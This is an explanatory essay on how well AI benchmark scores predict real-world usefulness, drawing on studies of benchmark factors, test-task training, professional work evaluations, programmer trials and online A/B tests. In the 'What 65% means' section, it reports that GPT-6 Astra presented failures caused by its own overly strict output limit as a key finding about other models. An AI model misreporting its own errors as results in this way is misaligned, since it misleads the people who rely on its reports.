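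This second component matters to anyone whose task resembles the benchmarks at either end of the table. An average over all seven benchmarks would combine those with positive weights and those with negative weights, so a model's strength in office work and its weakness with video would partly cancel out. Someone who wants a model to operate accounting software would do better to compare scores on the first three benchmarks, and someone who wants to search security footage would do better to start with VideoMME. The developer's name is a poorer guide, because these models date from 2024 and 2025 and developers' priorities change.

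Combining benchmarks still helps when the target isn't known in advance. Ho and colleagues used their index to predict each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model completes it 50% of the time. The r² was 0.85, against a median of 0.62 for 18 single benchmarks. A few single benchmarks did better, but each of those comparisons covered at most 13 models.

### Three explanations for the general component

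Epoch AI describes two ways the general component could arise. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would rise together in both worlds.

The difference matters to a buyer with an unusual task, such as cataloguing old railway timetables. In the deep world, a model with a better average should be better at this task too, whereas in the contingent world it will be better only if somebody trained it on similar work. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A stronger test would check whether scores on an unusual, unleaked benchmark follow the general component,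 but outsiders can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to the correlations between abilities, not how many there are. Having fifty skills is therefore not evidence that a model has a general ability, and in the contingent world, correlations between those skills wouldn't be evidence of one either.

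A second explanation is scale. Larger models trained with more computing power tend to do better on most tests, so the first component may largely reflect model size. A third explanation is that developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the tests, which could raise many scores together.

### Separating capability from size and measurement error

Kearns tried to separate size from capability. Principal component analysis treats all variation as capability, including errors caused by a benchmark's wording or answer format. Factor analysis, the method psychologists prefer, adds an error term for each test but ignores the size of the model. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" includes both:

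capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

adjusted score = L₁ × capability 1 + … + L₅ × capability 5 + error

The weights w differ between capabilities, and the weights L differ between tests. The adjustment accounts for the S-shaped relation between capability and scores. It also accounts for lucky guesses, so a score of 50% on questions with two options, for example, counts as no skill.

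Kearns applied this to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. The rank correlation between any two kinds averaged 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement but leaves much of it unexplained.

An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation. The structured model found three large factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest in counting and reading tables, the second in sarcasm and everyday causes, and the third in keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for the size of the language models. The thesis's own results make this doubtful, because a version with adjusted scores but no information about size gave almost the same split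 (41%, 37% and 14%). The adjustment therefore probably broke up the dominant factor. All three new factors also correlate with size.

Kearns then left out one kind of puzzle at a time and predicted how the best fifth of models scored on it, fitting the prediction to the results of the other four fifths.

| Prediction based on | Mean squared error (adjusted scores) |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
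| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

The difference between the first two methods isn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single kind of puzzle. But both methods did better than model size on all 19, so the other scores contain information about a model that its size doesn't. The test covers only multiple-choice puzzles from one benchmark, and Kearns acknowledges that they are contrived and don't resemble real-world tasks.

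### Training on the test task

The third explanation is "training on the test task", in which a developer trains a model on the same kind of task as the test but not on the test items, for example by including many multiple-choice questions in the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this practice from contamination. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it distorts comparisons if some models have had more of this training than others.

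They tested 56 language models on MMLU and on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. To compare newer models with older ones fairly, they fitted the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

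Next, they fine-tuned every model, which means training it further for a particular task. All models got the same data for each benchmark, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After this training, the newer models no longer had a lead. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models. Those models gained a lead over the other older models similar to the one the newer models had shown, and it disappeared when both groups got the same training.

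| Lead in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal preparation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prepared older models over unprepared ones | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal preparation | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Memorised test items are an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday situations), newer models had no significant lead under the usual scoring, which takes the answer the model assigns the highest probability. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. The questions were the same, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

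Practice with multiple-choice questions has some value, since a user's task may also require picking from a list. But if a model leads on benchmarks because it is familiar with multiple choice, its lead is a poor predictor of how well it will draft letters.

### Equal preparation and agreement between rankings

If benchmarks disagree partly because models are unequally prepared for them, preparing the models equally should reduce the disagreement. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training data, producing 1,464 versions, and ranked the models before and after fine-tuning.

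Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of the pairs before and 88% after.

| | Models as supplied | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ, all benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
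| First component's share of variation | 70% | 86% |
| The same, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

The general component grew when models were equally prepared, so unequal preparation seems mostly to have made benchmarks disagree. If developers' training on test-like tasks were the component's main source, equal preparation should have shrunk it. The component also rose with the computing power used in training, which fits the explanation based on scale. For models without instruction training, rankings by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning closely matched their later benchmark rankings (average τ 0.78).

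Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rankings should also carry over to practitioners' own tasks, but they tested only other benchmarks. Their models have at most 14 billion parameters, and including very weak ones, such as the smallest GPT-2, raises the agreement between rankings. Fang and colleagues prepared image networks equally by training every one on each practical dataset, but ImageNet accuracy still predicted little among the better networks.

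The rankings also show specifically which model will be best after fine-tuning. That is useful to a hospital that plans to train a model on its own reports. But most customers use a model as supplied, so differences in preparation affect the performance they get. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing equally prepared models in addition to ordinary testing. They also note that many benchmarks no longer come with training data and that some companies don't easily allow customers to fine-tune their models.

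Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that the choice of training data matters too. One model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset they trained it on. Their alternative uses only one question with a known answer to teach the model the format. The model then practises on the benchmark's other questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often. The choice of the first question changed accuracy by less than one point.

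After this preparation, two mathematics benchmarks that had ranked models quite differently ranked them much more similarly. The preparation also nearly eliminated the average 27-point lead reported for specially trained reasoning models over the model they were built from, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task.

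Equal preparation could also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 conference paper, treats benchmarks as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing strategy alone. With equal preparation, under mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

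### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute, a co-author of both studies of preparation, thinks that rankings can be reliable even when scores are not, as happened when ImageNet models were tested on new photographs. ImageNet competitors mostly trained on the same pictures, while language-model developers each use their own, often secret, data. Hardt and his colleagues see this difference as one reason rankings of language models are less stable, and equal preparation as a way to restore the conditions ImageNet competitors had. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

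### Human preference votes

These studies are good evidence that a model's scores on some benchmarks predict its scores on others. They can't show that the scores predict usefulness, because none of them includes data on how well the models served people.

Votes on LMArena's Chatbot Arena leaderboard come closer to measuring real-world performance, because people choose between answers to their own questions. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) plotted models' scores there against their scores on two versions of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Models with higher puzzle scores didn't necessarily have higher preference scores. They take this as evidence that tests of "intelligence" are poor predictors of practical value. The result is weaker evidence against averages, because ARC-AGI is a narrow test that most averages would combine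 with several others.

Dhar and colleagues would rather measure "generality", a model's expected performance over all the tasks in its environment, which is an average weighted by how often each task occurs. They add that two models with the same average can fail on different tasks, so a user whose tasks are mostly hard may find one of them much better.

Benchmarks and preferences may therefore disagree partly because of how benchmark questions are weighted. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes a method that weights individual questions so that the total score ranks models in the same order as a set of preferences. The experiments use 4,364 models and 21,065 questions. But the preferences come from a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges, so a close match wouldn't show that people agree with the new ranking.

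Even real votes only partly reflect how well a model works in use. Visitors to a public website ask different questions from a company's staff, and they usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, a tenant who asks for a summary of a lease may vote for the clearer of two answers and discover that it left out the notice period only after missing the deadline.

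## Language models on professional work

Several research groups have compared language models' work with what a professional would have produced, which people who vote on a chatbot's answer seldom do. The groups give models work that people do for a living and ask experienced judges whether the result is good enough.

### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Two of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A buyer who relied on the index could have picked Astra, with a selection loss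 of 17 points on this work.

None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models also rated their own output above better human work, which is a good reason to have people do the grading.

An October round tested slightly older models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt per task and no human help.

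| Round | Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average on Epoch AI's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | about 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | roughly the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

The index value for Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In October, one model scored three points higher than another on the index, but the two did about equally well on professional work. In November, the two models compared had nearly the same score, but one did much better on the work.

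Models with similar index values can have different strengths. When GPT-6 Astra was new, its index value was 166 and Fable 5.1's was 164. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate values for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167.

Eleven tasks are too few to measure such differences precisely. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval of about ±17 points. A 17-point lead could then just barely be due to chance, and the models that tied in October could really differ by nearly as much. The tasks also come from a single employer, which does unusual work.

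### What 65% means

A score of 65% means the output met 65% of the items on a grading list, or rubric. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that such output still fails the task, because Epoch AI would reject or revise it if an employee submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited the length of their output too strictly, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer had made a simple one.

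An average over rubric items doesn't show how many tasks a model can do unaided. A model that meets every item on eight tasks out of ten and none on the other two averages 80%, and it could do eight tasks unaided. A model that meets 80% of the items on every task has the same average but could do none of them unaided.

The choice of tasks also affects the average score. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but the average then understates how much of the whole job they can do, and scores from different rounds become hard to compare.

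Astra does better on other professional tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested recent models on 206 tasks from 14 specialist data suppliers, in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly in software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. A rough tie on a general index may therefore fairly summarise two models that lead on different work, but it doesn't help a law firm or a research group choose between them.

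### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses a much larger and more varied set of work. Mazeika, Geralnik and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced it to measure whether progress on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning leads to automation of paid work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed it. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real freelance assignments that took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. The assignments cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development.

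Freelancers supplied the instructions, the input files and the work they had delivered. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* reports that reviewers checked that these materials were complete and anonymous. An AI agent, a language model that can use software tools, attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the score, called the automation rate, as the share of projects in which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

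An agent therefore gets no credit for a project that is nearly right. Sehwag, one of the researchers, says in HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that no client will pay for a window design with the wrong dimensions, for example, even if the drawing looks attractive.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. These rates correspond to six, five and four successes out of 240 projects, so their order means very little.

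By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was reporting 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of this rise may come from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and check its work. In November 2026 Anthropic published a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. The next-highest models in its table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were at about 21%.

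### Low level, same order

On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent at first failed 97.5% of the projects, a far worse result than other tests of professional work had suggested. At about the same time, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues concluded in *GDPval*, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. GDPval also uses realistic tasks, drawn from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. But it consists of digital knowledge work, while many freelance projects require 3D models, audio or video. A buyer therefore can't tell what success rate to expect just from knowing that a benchmark uses realistic professional work.

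The four models with both figures rank in the same order on Epoch AI's index and on the automation rate.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

GPT-5 is more than a year older than Fable 5.2 and had weaker scaffolding, so it would rank last on almost any test. The index also ranks the other three models correctly, including the tie, which is more informative. But three models are a very small sample, and nobody could have predicted from the index alone that a five-point lead would nearly double the automation rate.

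The rise may be this steep because a client needs every part of a project to be right. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

On a benchmark that scores each requirement separately, the score would rise steadily from 70% to 90% while the share of finished projects rose twelvefold. Real requirements aren't independent, so the table only illustrates that few projects may succeed even when benchmark scores are high, and that the share of projects that succeed can change quickly.

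The automation rate weights every project equally, regardless of its value. Scale AI gives a median project value of $200. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total value at $144,000, an average of $600 per project, so a few expensive projects evidently account for much of the money. If agents succeed mainly on the cheaper projects, the 41.3% that Fable 5.2 completes would account for less than 41.3% of the total pay.

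### Code that passed the tests

Software offers a more direct comparison because people can judge the same output that a benchmark has scored. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if it passes the project's automatic tests. In real projects, programmers called maintainers decide whether to merge a fix into the shared code. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes by five models. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

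Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Before this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were only a third to a half of their benchmark scores. Even after it, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the models' fixes that had passed the tests.

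Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the original problem, even though they had passed the tests. It seems to have been rarer for a valid fix to fail the tests. In a small check of failed fixes for 27 bugs, the maintainers found a valid fix for only one of the bugs.

The adjustment is rather uncertain because the 68% is based on 47 human fixes and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A raw acceptance rate of 34% could therefore mean an adjusted rate from 42% to 62%. The reviewers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the models' fixes easier to accept.

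On average, the benchmark scores were about 24 points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates. Acceptance rates still rose as newer models came out, though perhaps more slowly than benchmark scores. The estimated difference in growth was 9.6 points a year, but it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best of their time. As with the freelance projects, the evidence that benchmarks overstate how well models perform is much stronger than the evidence that they misstate how fast models improve.

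The benchmark did not measure a difference in code quality between models. GPT-5 had 61 fixes that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. This difference would matter more to a company that maintains its software for years than to one that needs a script for an afternoon.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the code. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

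### Occupations without a benchmark

These studies cover only a small part of professional work. In October 2026 the company Mercor mapped 29 benchmarks onto US occupations and found that only 208 of 923 occupations (23%) had any task that the benchmarks covered well. Many of the others are manual jobs, such as roofing, that nobody would give to a language model, so the share is probably higher for desk work. Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps. Its *Frontier data for frontier AI* advertises data, evaluations and training work to AI developers, and lists the top five AI labs as customers.

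*Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes another study that matched benchmark items to US work activities, usually by sampling about 300 items from each large benchmark. The study found that tests of AI agents mostly measure software engineering. It matched 8,622 items to computer and mathematical occupations, far more than to office and administrative work. An average over such benchmarks gives programming more weight than an insurance office would choose, though it may still rank models correctly for insurance work.

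Adding tasks to a benchmark can change how models rank, even when the tasks are for occupations it already covers. Mercor extended GDPval with unpublished tasks and lists five models' scores on both versions.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's unpublished version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
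| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.2, because Fable 5 moves from last place to first. Picking Grok 4.6 for its public score would result in a selection loss of 3.5 points on the unpublished tasks. As with the private speech recordings, the scores alone can't show how much of the change comes from tuning to the public version and how much from different tasks. The public scores of the other four models are within 1.5 points of each other, so changes in their order are unsurprising.

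### From acceptable work to time saved

Judges who know the profession can spot errors that an automatic test would miss, such as a wrong dimension or a badly designed experiment. But they judge finished work outside the workplace where someone would use it. For example, an evaluator can measure a window on a drawing, but nobody orders glass based on that drawing. The models in METR's and Epoch AI's tests also couldn't ask a colleague what a vague instruction meant.

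Whether an agent saves time at a given acceptance rate depends on how long people take to check its work. Suppose a project takes a freelancer 11.5 hours, checking an agent's version takes two hours, and the freelancer starts from scratch whenever the agent's version isn't good enough.

| Agent's success rate | Average hours per project with the agent | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 13.2 | −1.7 |
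| 21% | 11.1 | 0.4 |
| 41.3% | 8.8 | 2.7 |

The agent saves time only if its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the full working time, here 2/11.5, or about 17%. If checking took five hours, the freelancer would lose time even with the agent that has a 41.3% success rate. The freelancer would save more time if parts of a failed version were usable, and less if the client later found mistakes the freelancer had missed.

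## Trials with users and records of systems in service

A model's work can satisfy expert judges without helping the people who use it. For example, a correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient who misunderstands it. Trials with users measure the benefit directly, so they can test the strongest meaning of "good proxy", which is that the model with the better average helps its users more.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who uses a system, or which tasks people may use it for, and then compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects on average, so a large enough difference in results is due to the system. A live A/B test is a randomised trial inside a running service. For example, a website shows one version to some visitors and another to the rest, and the company compares what the two groups do, such as how many book a room.

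### Medical questions from the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) published a randomised trial, led from Oxford, in which members of the public used language models to judge medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the likely condition, such as meningitis, and choose a course of action, such as self-care or going to hospital. The results appear in Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*.

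| | Correct condition | Correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the complete scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | 34% | 44% |

People with a model did no better than people without one. The models alone were much better at naming conditions than at choosing what to do, while the people using them were somewhat better at choosing what to do. The gap between the models alone and the people using them was 61 percentage points for conditions but only 12 for courses of action, so no single correction would predict users' accuracy from the models' own.

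Raman and colleagues split the 61 points by changing one feature of the test at a time.

| What was scored | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to a doctor's complete description | 95% | |
| Model's answer to a single message written by a patient | 83% | 12 points |
| Model's answer in a conversation with a patient | 64% | 19 points |
| Patient's own answer after the conversation | 34% | 30 points |

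They attribute the first two drops to task assumptions, which concern whether the test resembles the conversations people will have with the model. Researchers can check these by collecting real conversations, and can then build a more realistic benchmark. They attribute the last drop to outcome assumptions, which concern whether the benchmark scores what matters. To check those, researchers have to observe what people do or what happens to them, because a benchmark that scores the model's answer measures neither.

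A better benchmark could therefore have revealed about half of the gap in this trial. Averaging over ten medical exams would not have helped, because exams normally give all the facts at once and score the model's own answer.

The 30 points are what remained after the other two steps, so they don't show why patients went wrong. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who dismisses a model's correct diagnosis of appendicitis. A patient might also have overlooked the right condition among several suggestions, which would call for a clearer answer rather than a more persuasive one. The paper adds that each step's contribution depends on the order of the steps and may not apply to other trials.

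Two other medical studies they discuss each show a single kind of assumption failing. A task assumption failed in Hager and colleagues (2024), where language models' accuracy was up to 15% lower on information from real hospital cases than on licensing exams. Abaluck and colleagues (2026) studied health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers rated notes written with a model's help more favourably, so an evaluation based on their opinions would have counted the system as a success. They also reconsidered their diagnoses and test orders, but they became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

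Raman and colleagues think that tests represent real use in programming, unlike in medicine, because code can be run in isolation. METR's work suggests that this is less clear. The maintainers it recruited rejected many fixes that had passed a benchmark's tests, and its trials with programmers produced results that hardly anyone had predicted.

### Experienced programmers and the tools of early 2025

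*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a study for which METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.

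A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. If it was, the programmers could use any tool, or none if they didn't expect it to help. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measured effect is

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the tasks. A negative value means that AI saved time.

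| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers took longer with AI and still believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Earlier experiments had found that AI reduced working time by 56% and 21%, but they used artificial tasks. In one experiment, programmers wrote a very basic web server that had to pass tests they could see. That task is much like a benchmark item and probably similar to a lot of the models' training data.

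Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the rest. Many of the likely reasons were specific to experts working on mature projects, so the result didn't mean that AI slowed programmers down in general. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion. Asking employees how much time a model saves them is therefore a poor substitute for timing their work.

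### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Trial and participants | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
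| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data only very weak evidence about the size of any speedup. It thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people who expected the most from AI stayed away. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

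One programmer admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks can hide a large speedup. If a programmer has four tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a fifth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it, AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, or by 45%. If the programmer keeps the fifth task out of the trial, the trial measures no change.

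Some participants also ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it unclear how long each task took. METR is therefore redesigning the study. Options include shorter, more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and allowing or forbidding AI for all of a programmer's work.

The 19% slowdown thus describes the tools of early 2025 and is no guide to those of late 2026. By February, METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, and models have improved greatly since then. The change among the original programmers also fits the idea that models with better benchmark scores help people more. But it isn't a clean comparison of old and new models, because programmers weren't randomly assigned to them, had more practice with AI by the later period, and chose their tasks differently.

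*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes automatic records of work that the company Faros AI had collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams by May 2026. Individual programmers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

Such records cover far more people than a trial can, but the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes in the companies may partly explain the growth rates. Those rates are also hard to weigh against each other, because rare incidents can triple and still do less harm than the extra work is worth. The records are still useful because a programmer's faster work can create more work for colleagues, which a trial that times individual tasks may miss.

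### Booking.com's live tests

Online services can compare models in use much more cheaply, because they have many visitors and can record what each visitor does. The travel site Booking.com runs many such tests. By 2024 it had more than 480 machine-learning models making 400 billion predictions a day, according to InfoQ (2026).

In a 2019 conference paper, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez of Booking.com compared models' improvements offline, on stored data, with their improvements in live tests. According to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, the comparison covers 23 cases in which the company tested a new model against a successful existing one. Offline, the company scored classifiers by ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. It scored models that rank items by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of scores of 1 when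 the right item is first in the list, 1/2 when it is second, 1/3 when it is third, and so on. In the live tests, it measured business results such as the conversion rate, the share of visitors who make a booking.

The correlation between the offline gains and the business gains was −0.1. With 23 comparisons, the standard formula gives a 90% confidence interval from about −0.44 to 0.26. The interval rules out a strong positive correlation but not a modest one.

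The offline tests concerned Booking.com's own prediction problems, so they should have been a closer proxy than any public benchmark. Bernardi and colleagues give four possible reasons why the gains didn't carry over:

- The business value may be saturated. If visitors already see the hotels they want, a better ranking can't produce many more bookings.
- The old and new models may agree for most visitors, so few people experience any difference.
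- Predictions that are too accurate can unsettle people, which the paper calls the uncanny valley effect.
- The model may have become too good at a proxy, such as getting clicks. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. People clicked, presumably to compare them, but ended up with too many similar choices and booked less.

Under the first two explanations, someone who picks the model with the better offline score gains little, but that model may be no worse than the other. Under the last two, it can be the wrong choice. A correlation over 23 cases can't show how often each explanation applies.

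The second problem also makes a real gain harder to detect. Suppose two models give different results for 15% of visitors, and the new model increases bookings by 2% among them. Over all visitors, the increase is only 0.3%. Booking.com therefore compares models only on visitors for whom their results differ, according to *150 successful machine learning models* (2019). In this example, that requires about a seventh as much traffic as a test that counts everyone.

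A more accurate model can also lose bookings because it is slower. When Booking.com deliberately made its pages respond about 30% more slowly, the conversion rate fell by about 0.5%.

The result concerns further improvements to good models, because every comparison started from a model that had already proved its value. Proxies look weakest in this setting because the models span a narrow range of quality (range restriction). Offline scores may still be useful for rejecting bad models. The result also doesn't mean that machine learning was of little use to the company, whose machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects.

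### Other online services

Booking.com's experience seems fairly typical of recommender systems, which suggest products, films or hotels. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) reviews studies that compared algorithms offline and with real users. In most of them, the algorithm with the best offline accuracy was neither the most successful online nor the one users found most accurate. In a few, the offline results did predict the results with users. The review concludes that each business has to check for itself whether offline results predict online ones.

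Advertising provides some evidence on the other side. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) plots models' offline scores against the revenue they earned in live tests. The relation was generally closer at the pre-ranking stage than at the earlier matching stage. The researchers think offline scores remain a good guide only if the scored part of the system largely determines the final result. A model's score is therefore a weaker guide for a company that runs the model alongside several others than for one that relies on that model alone.

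Airbnb's search engine is another favourable case. *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019) reports that both the main offline score and the gains in bookings improved as the company introduced new models. But the first neural network it put into service had no effect on bookings, and the company's engineers acknowledge that more attempts failed than succeeded. A chart of the successes may make the offline score look like a better predictor than it was when the engineers were choosing between models.

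### Trials that vary the model

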